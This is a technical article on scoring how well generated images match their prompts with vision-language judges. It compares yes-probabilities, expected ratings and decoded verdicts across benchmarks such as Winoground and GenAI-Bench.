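expected rating = Σ *s* × P(*s*) / Σ P(*s*), with both sums over *s* = 1, …, 5

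Suppose a judge gives one image a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with 0.5 and a 5 with 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that aren't ratings. Its expected rating is (0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0) / 0.9 = 4.0. If the probabilities for a second image are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, its expected rating is 4.4, although greedy decoding would produce a 4 for both images. The renormalised yes-probability is the simplest case of this calculation, with "no" worth 0 and "yes" worth 1.

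Dividing by the total probability of the allowed answers also matters when the judge gives a number. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate other language models' text from 0 to 100, then multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, without this division. If "30" has a probability of 60% and "40" has 40%, the result is 34. If a fifth of the probability instead went to other tokens, with the two numbers in the same proportion, the result would fall to about 27, as if the judge had given a rating of zero one time in five.

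A scale up to 100 also requires a tokenizer that encodes each number as one token. If it splits "40" into "4" and "0", the first token doesn't distinguish 4 from 40, so a scale of single digits is safer. Averaging hides uncertainty, because a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same expected rating as one that puts it all on 3.

### How well the image predicts the prompt

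We can also drop the question altogether and ask how probable the prompt's own words are once the model has seen the image. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, called this the VisualGPTScore. VQAScore grew out of it. For a text of *m* tokens, the model computes the probability of each token given the image and the tokens before it, and the score is the geometric mean:

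VisualGPTScore = exp( (1/*m*) Σ log P(token *k* | earlier tokens, image) )

The mean keeps long prompts from scoring lower just because they have more factors. Because the whole text is known in advance, the model can compute all the probabilities in one pass. Two recent methods use a nearly identical score to reward image generators during training. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean. SpectraReward, introduced in *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the logarithm of that mean, which ranks images in the same order.

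This readout shows which words the image fails to support. When Huang and colleagues scored a picture of five cats against a prompt for two, the drop in probability was mainly at the word "Two". When a chair replaced a guitar, the drop was at "guitar". They show this for only two kinds of error, with four pairs of images for each. Averaging over a long prompt can easily dilute such a drop. If one token out of 60 loses 3 units of log-probability, the average falls by only 0.05.

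The main drawback is that some sentences are more probable than others whatever the image shows. "People are cooking in a kitchen" is a more common caption than "people are posing in a kitchen", so it can get the higher score even for a photograph of people posing. This preference is the *language prior*. By Bayes' rule,

P(text | image) = P(text) × P(image | text) / P(image)

and the first factor, P(text), has nothing to do with the image. Dividing by it removes the prior.

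When we compare images made for the same prompt, however, the prior cancels. Suppose the "posing" sentence has an average log-probability of −3.0 without an image, −2.2 with image 1 and −2.6 with image 2. Subtracting the prior gives 0.8 and 0.4, so image 1 leads by 0.4 either way. When the prompts differ, the correction can change the order. Suppose the "cooking" sentence has an average log-probability of −2.0 without an image and −1.9 with image 3. Image 3 has a higher raw score than image 1 (−1.9 against −2.2), but a lower score after the correction (0.1 against 0.8).

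Winoground tests whether a model can choose the right caption for an image (the text score) and the right image for a caption (the image score). With LLaVA-1.5, the 2023 study estimated the prior by showing the model random noise in place of an image. Dividing by this prior raised the text score from 36.3% to 44.3% but left the image score at 37.0%. Huang and colleagues leave the correction out because their training compares only images for the same prompt, and the correction doesn't change those comparisons.

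The prior alone can also produce high scores that look like visual understanding. On a word-order test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, where the wrong captions are scrambled versions of the right one, the captioning model BLIP chose the right caption 99.1% of the time when given only noise in place of the image. The prior also affects a correlation pooled over many prompts, the usual measure on GenAI-Bench, so that measure may understate how well an uncorrected prompt likelihood chooses among images for one prompt.

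### Should the question influence how the model reads the image?

When the image tokens come before the question, as in LLaVA-1.5, the network encodes the image the same way whether the question is about counting eggs or reading a sign. Lin and colleagues considered this a handicap, noting that people look at a scene differently depending on their task. They therefore built CLIP-FlanT5, which combines LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder with FlanT5, a language model whose encoder lets all input tokens influence one another. A separate decoder then produces the answer.

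CLIP-FlanT5 had the same training data as LLaVA-1.5, which uses the *decoder-only* Llama-2, where each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. CLIP-FlanT5 with an 11-billion-parameter language model beat the 13-billion version of LLaVA-1.5 on all seven benchmarks, including Winoground (46.0% against 29.8%). Even a version with 3 billion parameters reached 34.8% on Winoground. But FlanT5 had also been trained on more than 400 language datasets, many of them with difficult questions and answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the encoder. Training on questions about images clearly mattered, because the large CLIP-FlanT5 scored 11.0% when trained on image captions alone.

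Current decoder-only backbones have mostly overtaken CLIP-FlanT5. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore on eleven of them, and ten had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than CLIP-FlanT5 on GenAI-Bench. Ten also did on RichHF-18K, but only five did on the easier TIFA160. Qwen3-VL-4B, which they tested separately, also scored lower than CLIP-FlanT5 on TIFA160 (0.66 against 0.70). Model size and family still matter, since the three InternVL3.5 models and the two smaller Gemma 4 models scored below 46% on Winoground, while Qwen3.5-27B reached 75.5%.

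These results show that a judge can do well without a two-way encoder. They don't rule out that such an encoder helps, because the newer models also differ in their training data and vision encoders. A fair test would train a current model with and without one. An experiment that needs less compute is to put the question before the image in a decoder-only model, so that the image tokens can depend on the question. However, a model trained with the image first may handle this order badly.

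### What access to the model does this require?

To compute a yes-probability, we need the probabilities of the first answer token. Anyone who runs an open model can read the logits for the whole vocabulary without changing the model. If the model normally writes its reasoning first, we have to turn that off or read the probabilities where the answer begins.

With a closed model, this score can be computed only if the provider returns probabilities. OpenAI's interface didn't return them for GPT-4's vision model in 2024, so Lin and colleagues couldn't run VQAScore on it. The interface does return them for GPT-4o, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* uses them to calculate its expected ratings.

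Some interfaces list only the most probable tokens. If "yes" isn't on the list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed, but we can't tell how low it is, so several bad images may end up tied. An expected rating has the same problem when some ratings are missing from the list.

The prompt likelihood requires more access to the model, because the words to be scored are part of the input. An interface that reports probabilities only for generated tokens doesn't provide the probabilities of those words, so in practice this method usually needs an open model.

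## Why can the probability say more than the verdict?

A yes/no judge computes a probability for "yes" before decoding turns it into a written verdict. If all the probability is on "yes" and "no", greedy decoding produces "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. All outputs on the same side of that threshold therefore get the same verdict, even when their probabilities differ.

The table gives invented numbers for four images generated from one prompt. The last two columns show what happens if the judge is biased towards "yes".

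| Image | Human rating | Yes-probability | Verdict | Biased yes-probability | Biased verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.97 | yes | 0.996 | yes |
| B | 4 | 0.88 | yes | 0.982 | yes |
| C | 3 | 0.62 | yes | 0.923 | yes |
| D | 1 | 0.41 | no | 0.837 | yes |

The four images form six pairs, and the yes-probability orders all six as the human ratings do. The verdicts match the human order on the three pairs that include D and tie the other three. The pairwise accuracy of Deutsch and colleagues is therefore 1.0 for the probability and 0.5 for the verdicts.

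We can compute the verdict from the probability, but we can't recover the probability from the verdict. The probability therefore contains at least as much information, though the extra information may not be useful. If the judge had given 0.62 to A and 0.97 to C, it would have ordered the three tied pairs backwards, and the verdicts would have been the better score.

### A yes-bias moves the threshold

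Some judges answer "yes" too readily, as LLaVA-1.5 did in the tests of Lin and colleagues. The simplest model of this bias adds a constant to the log-odds of every image. In our example the log-odds are 3.48, 1.99, 0.49 and −0.36, and adding 2 to each gives the biased probabilities in the table. All four verdicts are now "yes", so they don't rank any image above another. The ranking by probability doesn't change, because adding the same number to every log-odds preserves their order. AUROC doesn't change either, since it is invariant under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes.

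This bias has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original probabilities from 0.5 to 0.12. Someone who knew about the bias could correct for it by raising the threshold on the biased probabilities from 0.5 to 0.88, which would reject D again, but they couldn't make this correction from the four "yes" verdicts alone.

Psychologists make the same distinction when they study whether people notice a faint stimulus. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises signal detection theory, in which *sensitivity* is how far apart the evidence is with and without the stimulus, and the *criterion* is how much evidence a person requires before saying "yes". A single set of yes/no answers shows performance at only one criterion. If people also rate their confidence, researchers can draw an entire ROC curve (hits against false alarms at every criterion), as *New approaches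 to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* explains. A judge's yes-probabilities also let researchers draw the whole curve.

Language models also differ in their criteria. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a tool in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Each case had a score from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would help, and the correct boundary between "no" and "yes" was 0. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same size had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A threshold that suits one release of a judge may therefore be wrong for the next.

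### When the bias depends on the prompt

A bias preserves the ranking only if it is the same for all the outputs we compare. Suppose A and C were made for one prompt and B and D for another, and the judge has the yes-bias of 2 only on the second prompt. The probabilities are now 0.97 for A, 0.62 for C, 0.982 for B and 0.837 for D.

The judge still ranks the images correctly within each prompt, but it gets two of the four comparisons across prompts wrong. B now scores higher than A, and D, which people rated 1, scores higher than C, which they rated 3. The rank correlation over all four images falls from 1 to 0.6.

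Pooling over prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 text prompts. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Agreement within prompts is therefore the better measure for a judge that will choose among images for one prompt.

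A fixed threshold is especially likely to turn an informative probability into a poor verdict. *FineGRAIN* (2025) turned VQAScore into a verdict by setting a threshold of 0.9. The verdicts agreed with human labels 57.7% of the time on average, but less than 30% of the time when the prompt asked for written text in the image. A coin flip would agree half the time, so a lack of information alone can't explain the lower figure. The threshold may be in the wrong place. If 80% of these images are wrong and nearly all the images, right or wrong, score above 0.9, agreement is about 20% even if the wrong images score lower than the right ones.

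Asking each question in two opposite forms reduces this kind of bias. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) asks whether the answer to a question about the image is the expected one, then whether it is the opposite, and averages the first yes-probability with 1 minus the second. A bias towards "yes" raises both probabilities, so the errors partly cancel in the average. If the bias of 2 affects both forms equally, B gets 0.74 and D gets 0.46, which restores the correct order of the four images. Taking half the difference between the two log-odds would remove such a bias completely.

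### What the ties cost in AUROC

For match-or-not labels, we can calculate exactly how much a verdict loses. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of matching images that the judge accepts, and TNR, the true-negative rate, the share of non-matching images that it rejects. For a random matching image and a random non-matching one, the verdict gets the order right when it accepts the first and rejects the second. It ties when it accepts both or rejects both, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Therefore

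AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½ [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = ½ (TPR + TNR)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of matching images and rejects 60% of the others. If we pair each matching image with each non-matching one, the verdicts order 54% of the pairs correctly, reverse 4% and tie 42%. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.75. The yes-probability changes only the order of the tied pairs, so it raises the AUROC only if it orders more than half of them correctly. At 70%, the AUROC would be 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.83.

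Reducing a score to a yes/no verdict loses information even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose the judge's scores for matching and non-matching images follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. The full score has an AUROC of 0.86 wherever the threshold lies. The verdict has an AUROC of 0.77 if the threshold is halfway between the centres, and 0.61 if it is 1.5 standard deviations more lenient than that.

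In a pilot test reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI and stated their confidence. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI, so even with no false alarms their verdicts could reach an AUROC of at most (0.16 + 1) / 2 = 0.58. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

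For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was between 0.20 and 0.34, so its ratings tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Laubrock points out that a bias can't cause this, because it shifts the criterion equally for all texts and doesn't change their order. These ratings were stated confidences about text, not token probabilities about images, but in both cases, if the evidence is misleading, a finer score only reproduces the error in more detail.

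With a rating scale, the probabilities can also reverse the order in which the verdicts rank two images. Suppose a judge gives one image a 5 with probability 0.4 and a 2 with probability 0.6, and gives another a 3 with probability 1. Greedy decoding rates the images 2 and 3, but their expected ratings are 3.2 and 3.0. The guarantee that probabilities only break ties therefore holds only for yes/no verdicts.

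### Sampling the verdict many times

When we sample the verdict *N* times, the share of "yes" answers estimates the yes-probability *p* with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

To tell image A (0.97) from image B (0.88) by sampling answers, we have to detect a difference of 0.09. A single answer has a variance of 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 for A and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106 for B, so with *N* answers per image, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.135 / *N*). For 0.09 to be two standard errors, *N* must be about 67, or 134 calls for the two images. With ten answers per image, the estimates put the images in the right order 61% of the time, tie 30% of the time, and put them in the wrong order 9% of the time.

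This assumes sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so 0.88 becomes 0.982 and 0.97 becomes 0.999. Separating the images then takes about 250 samples each. A low temperature makes each answer more repeatable, but it makes the share of "yes" answers a poorer score.

### How a flaw lowers the score without changing the answer

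A and B differ by 1.5 in log-odds. Suppose B's only flaw, a sleeve of the wrong colour, accounts for the whole difference. B still gets a "yes" because the rest of the picture is strong evidence of a match. If the same flaw reduced the log-odds by 1.5 in an image that started at 1, the yes-probability would fall from 0.73 to 0.38 and the verdict would change to "no". A subtle mismatch therefore changes the verdict only in images that were already close to the threshold, but it lowers the probability in all of them.

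A perception error leaves no such trace. If the vision encoder blurs the sleeve so much that both images produce the same internal state, their log-odds are also the same. The flaw can also be lost later. In most language models, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state, and the flaw may change those numbers in a way that leaves the sum the same.

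To test for this, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state directly. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had to find an exact copy of a squiggle in another image and reply with its letter, and it was right 41% of the time. A probe at the position of the answer got 64%, and probes that compared the two images' representations directly got 100%, though that last figure is less impressive than it seems because the squiggles were pixel-identical. Calibrating the log-probabilities of the answer letters didn't close the gap between 41% and 64%, so some of the information was in the network but not in the probabilities of its answers.

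A similar loss occurs in counting. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images in which the number of some item differed from the familiar one. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar number, a probe on its middle layers had favoured the correct number before the later layers shifted towards the familiar one. A yes-probability is computed after those layers, so a judge that miscounts in this way may be confidently wrong even though its earlier layers had the right count.

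### Are small differences just noise?

*UNIWORLD-V2* (2025), which trains image editors with a judge's scores, argues that if every image in a group scores above 0.95, the small differences between scores can't reliably show which image is better. Its example is a request to turn a car red, which most attempts fulfil.

We can test this by looking only at ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate pairs of text answers from 1 to 9. The written ratings tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On these tied pairs, the expected rating picked the answer that the benchmark labelled as better 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Multiplying each tie rate by the gain over a coin flip gives 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, so breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the expected rating's total accuracy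 advantage of 4.0 and 7.1 points.

*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) provides direct evidence for images as well. A judge accepted or rejected samples from an image generator. Choosing the accepted image with the highest token probability, instead of a random accepted one, improved overall results by up to 5.8% on GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts, colours and positions.

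Differences between expected ratings become noise when they are small enough. When Wang and colleagues extended the rating scale to 99, GPT-4o's expected ratings for the two answers rounded to the same whole number in 3% of pairs. In those roughly 90 pairs, the unrounded ratings picked the better answer only 53% of the time.

How we run the model also adds noise. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which logits between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. For image A, one step changes the probability by about 0.003. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) studies how compressing a vision-language model shifts its answer scores before any answer changes, so comparing scores from a compressed judge with scores from the original is unwise.

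A tie-break that is right 55% of the time is still better than choosing an image at random. Small score differences do more harm in training, where *UNIWORLD-V2* magnifies them by dividing the scores by their spread. To limit this, it discards groups whose scores are all high and close together.

### Don't people's ratings tie too?

When a judge separates two images that raters scored equally, it appears to add a difference that isn't there, but a judge may also tie images that raters scored differently. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's ratings tied on 67% of pairs and the reference scores tied on 16%, so at most a quarter of GPT-5's ties could be on pairs that the reference scores also tied.

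Landesberg also took 3,662 pairs on which GPT-5's ratings tied but the reference had a preference, and asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better. Its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many of the answers it had rated equally, but because the test asked a new question instead of reading the original ratings differently, it doesn't show that the rating probabilities contained the preference.

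We can always add ties to a fine-grained score, as the tie calibration of Deutsch and colleagues does. We can't choose the ties in a verdict, because they depend on where the threshold happens to lie. In our example, the verdict ties A with C, although people rated them two points apart.

### Confidence is not degree of match

A yes-probability of 0.88 is the judge's confidence that the image matches the prompt, not a measure of how closely it matches. Suppose a prompt asks for five eggs and a sharp, well-lit image shows four. People might rate it 4 out of 5, but a judge that counts well should give it a yes-probability near 0. An image too dark to count the eggs in might get 0.5 and rank above it.

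A better judge could agree less with graded ratings. On the usual scale, a rating of 4 already means a few discrepancies. A strict judge that detected every discrepancy would give A a probability near 1 and B, C and D probabilities near 0. It would order only the three pairs that include A, while our less certain judge orders all six.

Dong and colleagues found something similar in their test with tools. Models said "yes" much more often once the tool did no harm, but no model said it reliably more often when the tool helped a lot than when it helped a little. The questions were in text and had a clear right answer, so image judges may behave differently.

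Larger mismatches are usually easier to notice, so a judge tends to be more confident of a mismatch when it is larger. Consistent with this, Ramos and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.70 between a single yes-probability from Qwen3.5-27B and the 1-to-5 ratings on GenAI-Bench. The correlation could weaken as judges become more certain, though this is speculation.

To measure the degree of match, it is safer to ask the model for a rating and take the expected value. *UNIWORLD-V2* compared scoring methods with human preferences between edited images. A rating from 0 to 5 parsed from sampled text agreed with people on 60.8% of pairs, a score from the yes/no logits on 67.0%, and the expected rating on 74.7%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/194, which suggests a test of about 194 pairs. If so, the expected rating agreed with people on 15 more pairs than the yes/no score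 did, which makes it worth trying but is not enough to show that it is reliably better.

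## How much better does it match human ratings of images?

The best-known figures come from Winoground, where a judge has to match two photographs with two captions that use the same words. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 had a group score of 46.0%, meaning it made every match correctly on that share of examples. VIEScore, which uses ratings written by GPT-4's vision model, scored 34.5%. VQAScore scored 29.8% and DSG 15.5% when both used LLaVA-1.5.

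Neither comparison isolates the effect of how the score is read from the model's output. VQAScore and VIEScore ran on different models, and VQAScore uses a yes/no question while VIEScore uses a rating from 0 to 10. VQAScore and DSG were compared on the same model, but VQAScore uses one question about the whole caption and DSG uses a list of smaller questions.

An appendix to the same paper contains a cleaner test. Lin and colleagues ran CLIP-FlanT5 with both kinds of question and both readouts, which gives four Winoground group scores:

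| Questions | Decoded answers | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's list | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| One question about the whole caption | 15.3% | 46.0% |

On Winoground, reading the probability instead of the decoded answer adds 18.5 points with DSG's questions and 30.7 points with the single question. On EqBen, a similar matching test with 280 examples, it adds 23.6 and 26.5 points. Switching from DSG's questions to the single question matters less, adding 5.5 points on Winoground with decoded answers and 17.7 points with probabilities.

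Part of this advantage comes from how Winoground treats ties. A judge that gives one decoded answer per pairing earns the group point only if all four answers are right. Coin flips would earn it one time in 16, and random decimal scores one time in six. Fine-grained scores therefore do better on this test even when they contain no information about the image.

### Smaller gains on generated images

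The gains are smaller on human ratings of generated images, because many of the images differ a lot in quality and even a coarse score puts those in the right order. Lin and colleagues also used three sets of images that people had labelled as matching their text or not. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge for both methods, VQAScore had a higher AUROC than DSG on all three sets, with 0.822 against 0.788 on DrawBench, 0.706 against 0.690 on EditBench, and 0.794 against 0.762 on COCO-T2I.

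On TIFA160, the result depends on how we measure agreement. Each cell gives DSG's figure and then VQAScore's.

| Backbone | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 61.8% / 70.1% | 0.634 / 0.585 | 0.485 / 0.497 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.3% / 66.4% | 0.556 / 0.589 | 0.454 / 0.419 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 61.4% / 71.2% | 0.490 / 0.662 | 0.370 / 0.519 |

VQAScore has higher pairwise accuracy than DSG on all three backbones, by 8 to 12 points. But DSG has the higher Pearson correlation on InstructBLIP and the higher Kendall correlation on LLaVA-1.5. VQAScore is better on every measure only with CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained for this purpose. The pairwise figures include tie calibration, which may slightly inflate the accuracy of fine-grained scores.

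The advantage is clearer on the harder prompts of GenAI-Bench. With CLIP-FlanT5 as the judge for both methods, *GenAI-Bench* reports a pairwise accuracy of 64.1% for VQAScore and 54.6% for DSG.

### The same questions with two readouts

All these comparisons on generated images change both the questions and the readout, but the October 2026 test by Ramos and colleagues changes only the readout. Qwen3.5-27B wrote yes/no questions from each prompt (between five and six on average for GenAI-Bench) and then answered them from the image. The score was either the share of decoded "yes" answers or the average probability of "yes".

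| Readout | Winoground group score | GenAI-Bench rank correlation | NegBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded answers | 48.5% | 0.513 | 21.9% |
| Probability of "yes" | 64.8% | 0.546 | 19.1% |

As in 2024, the gain is large on Winoground and modest on human ratings. The increase of 0.033 on GenAI-Bench is probably not due to chance. Ramos and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, but the 95% interval for the difference between another pair of methods on the same 9,600 images was only ±0.006.

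On NegBench, the probability did slightly worse than the written verdict, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This is because the scoring rule counts "yes" as the right answer even when the caption says something is absent. A finer readout can't fix this, because it only measures more precisely how close the judge is to the wrong answer.

On Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore's rank correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench is 0.698 and DSG's is 0.549, a gap of 0.149. We estimate that the readout accounts for about 22% of this gap, since using probabilities gains 0.033.

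Even this is only a rough estimate, because Ramos and colleagues measured the gain on their own questions, not on DSG's. DSG's decoded answers (0.549) matched human ratings about as well as the probabilities for Ramos and colleagues' questions (0.546). Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than using probabilities instead of decoded answers, such as asking about the whole prompt at once or not assuming that every answer should be "yes". When Ramos and colleagues kept their questions and probabilities but took the expected answers from the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.67.

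The difficulty of the prompt also matters. For prompts that involve only objects, attributes, scenes and relations, the average probability over the new questions had a correlation of 0.661 with human ratings, close to VQAScore's 0.685 and above DSG's 0.591. For prompts that also involve skills such as counting, comparison or negation, its correlation fell to 0.357, below both DSG's 0.427 and VQAScore's 0.607, so reading probabilities is not enough to make a good score.

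### Picking the best of nine images

*GenAI-Bench* tested how well a judge chooses among images for one prompt, which pooled correlations don't show. For each of 800 prompts, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL each made nine images, and three people rated every image from 1 to 5. The table shows the average human rating of the image that each method scored highest. PickScore, included for comparison, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the preferences of web users.

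| Chosen by | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| DSG | 4.12 | 3.39 |
| PickScore | 4.09 | 3.47 |
| VQAScore | 4.25 | 3.56 |
| The human ratings themselves | 4.61 | 3.95 |

VQAScore achieved 38% of the possible improvement on DALL-E 3 and 40% on Stable Diffusion XL, while DSG achieved 16% and 14%. The true shares are probably higher, because the last row overstates the possible improvement. The image with the highest human rating is often one that the raters happened to rate generously.

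For DALL-E 3, nearly all of VQAScore's advantage over DSG came from difficult prompts. On basic prompts, VQAScore raised the average rating from 4.51 to 4.62 and DSG raised it to 4.61. On advanced prompts, VQAScore raised it from 3.77 to 4.05 and DSG only to 3.84. This may be because ties matter little on simple prompts, where DSG gives many images a perfect score but most of those images are good anyway.

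The researchers also looked through images on which VQAScore and the raters disagreed. VQAScore miscounted objects when there were many, overlooked details that filled only a small part of the picture, and misread ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. The researchers examined these cases by eye and didn't count them. The judge was CLIP-FlanT5, so current models may do better.

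### Eleven backbones

VQAScore can use a newer model in place of an older one without any training for the task. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore and DSG on eleven backbone models. Each cell gives VQAScore's result and then DSG's. The first three columns are rank correlations with human ratings, and the last is the Winoground group score in percent.

| Backbone | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground |
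|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.695 / 0.484 | 0.705 / 0.678 | 0.616 / 0.541 | 66.2 / 34.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.701 / 0.551 | 0.702 / 0.673 | 0.658 / 0.588 | 71.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 / 0.549 | 0.737 / 0.673 | 0.656 / 0.594 | 75.5 / 44.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.723 / 0.533 | 0.752 / 0.677 | 0.657 / 0.591 | 76.7 / 45.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.659 / 0.497 | 0.680 / 0.600 | 0.527 / 0.540 | 63.2 / 38.3 |
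| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.623 / 0.415 | 0.653 / 0.592 | 0.558 / 0.457 | 31.0 / 13.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.644 / 0.467 | 0.693 / 0.592 | 0.597 / 0.412 | 31.8 / 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.658 / 0.503 | 0.681 / 0.616 | 0.572 / 0.500 | 40.7 / 19.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.617 / 0.366 | 0.694 / 0.595 | 0.519 / 0.519 | 33.5 / 12.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.462 / 0.165 | 0.496 / 0.285 | 0.369 / 0.331 | 19.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.701 / 0.512 | 0.697 / 0.668 | 0.555 / 0.583 | 72.8 / 42.0 |

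On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore beats DSG on every backbone, by 0.15 to 0.30. Ten of its eleven results are higher than DSG's best (0.551), so the method mattered more there than the model. Its median lead is only about 0.07 on each of the other two image sets. On RichHF-18K, DSG tied with VQAScore on one backbone and beat it on two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. These are small differences on 955 images, but they show that VQAScore doesn't always do better, even with a strong judge.

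A larger model doesn't necessarily agree better with people. When VQAScore used the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 instead of the 4-billion one, its Winoground score rose by more than nine points, but its correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench stayed at about 0.70. Part of the reason may be that the raters disagree with each other, which no judge can predict. Larger models may also be better mostly at the fine distinctions that Winoground tests, which matter for few pairs of rated images.

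A newer model can also be a worse judge. Qwen3.8-27B scored lower than Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B in all four columns, with both methods. The weakest model, Gemma-4-12B, has no separate vision encoder and did worse than the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. So after changing the backbone, it is safer to compare the new scores with human ratings before relying on them.

### Evaluators trained for the task

Researchers can also train a model specifically to evaluate images. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 250,000 evaluations written by the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. The resulting model, DynEval-4B, writes its own questions about how well an image matches its prompt and about the image's quality, scores the image from 1 to 5 on each question, and averages the scores.

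DynEval-4B had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than VQAScore on all seven rated data sets that Marjit and colleagues used, including 0.595 against 0.553 on GenAI-Bench. (They also report correlations for four further benchmarks but note that these have no human annotations, so those results can't show agreement with people.) However, their figures for VQAScore match those for CLIP-FlanT5, a considerably older model than the one they fine-tuned. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore on Qwen3-VL-4B and compared it with published results for the trained evaluators:

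| Evaluator | Training for judging | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore on Qwen3-VL-4B | none | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DynEval-4B | evaluations by a larger model | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | human ratings | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.512 |

With the same backbone, VQAScore matches human ratings better than DynEval-4B on two of the three data sets. DynEval-4B, which uses written scores, leads on TIFA160 by more than VQAScore leads on either of the others. One reason may be that methods that use many small questions generally do well on TIFA160, whose prompts are simpler.

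DynEval-4B was trained on another model's judgments, so this comparison doesn't show that VQAScore beats models trained on human ratings. FGA-BLIP2 was trained on human ratings and scored lower than VQAScore on the same two data sets, but it is built on BLIP-2, an older model.

That comparison omits a stronger evaluator trained on human ratings. In *Q-Eval-100K*, Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2025) collected about 960,000 human annotations of 100,000 generated images and videos and used them to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B. The resulting Q-Eval-Score had a rank correlation of 0.757 with human ratings of GenAI-Bench images, higher than VQAScore achieved with its original backbone (0.556) or with any of the eleven newer ones. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues report excluding images made from GenAI-Bench prompts, some of which they had borrowed for their own data set.

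Q-Eval-Score also reads token probabilities, so its higher correlation doesn't show that written verdicts work better. It asks the model to choose "Excellent", "Good", "Fair", "Poor" or "Bad", gives these words values from 1 down to 0, and computes the expected rating from their probabilities. Without fine-tuning, the same procedure had a correlation of 0.529 on the researchers' own test images, slightly below VQAScore's 0.549. Fine-tuning on human ratings raised it to 0.822, so the improvement comes from those ratings.

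Training on the same data raised even CLIPScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench, from 0.174 to 0.681. CLIP can't have become very good at reading complicated prompts from this training alone. The training and test images came from the same generators, and several of these also appear in GenAI-Bench. A trained evaluator may therefore have partly learned to recognise which generator made an image and how well that generator usually does. If so, it would do worse on images from new generators.

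### Long prompts

VQAScore does noticeably worse when prompts are long. On 5,000 items with prompts of more than 25 words, Zhang and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.432 for its image scores, compared with 0.533 for CLIPScore and 0.620 for BLIP2Score, a similar method based on BLIP-2.

Those two methods had been fine-tuned on the researchers' data, while VQAScore apparently ran with its default weights, so the ranking is weak evidence about the readout. All the methods also did worse on long prompts than on the full test set. VQAScore's correlation fell the least, by 0.12, but it was also the lowest on the full set. BLIP2Score's fell by 0.15, and CLIPScore's and Q-Eval-Score's by 0.23 each.

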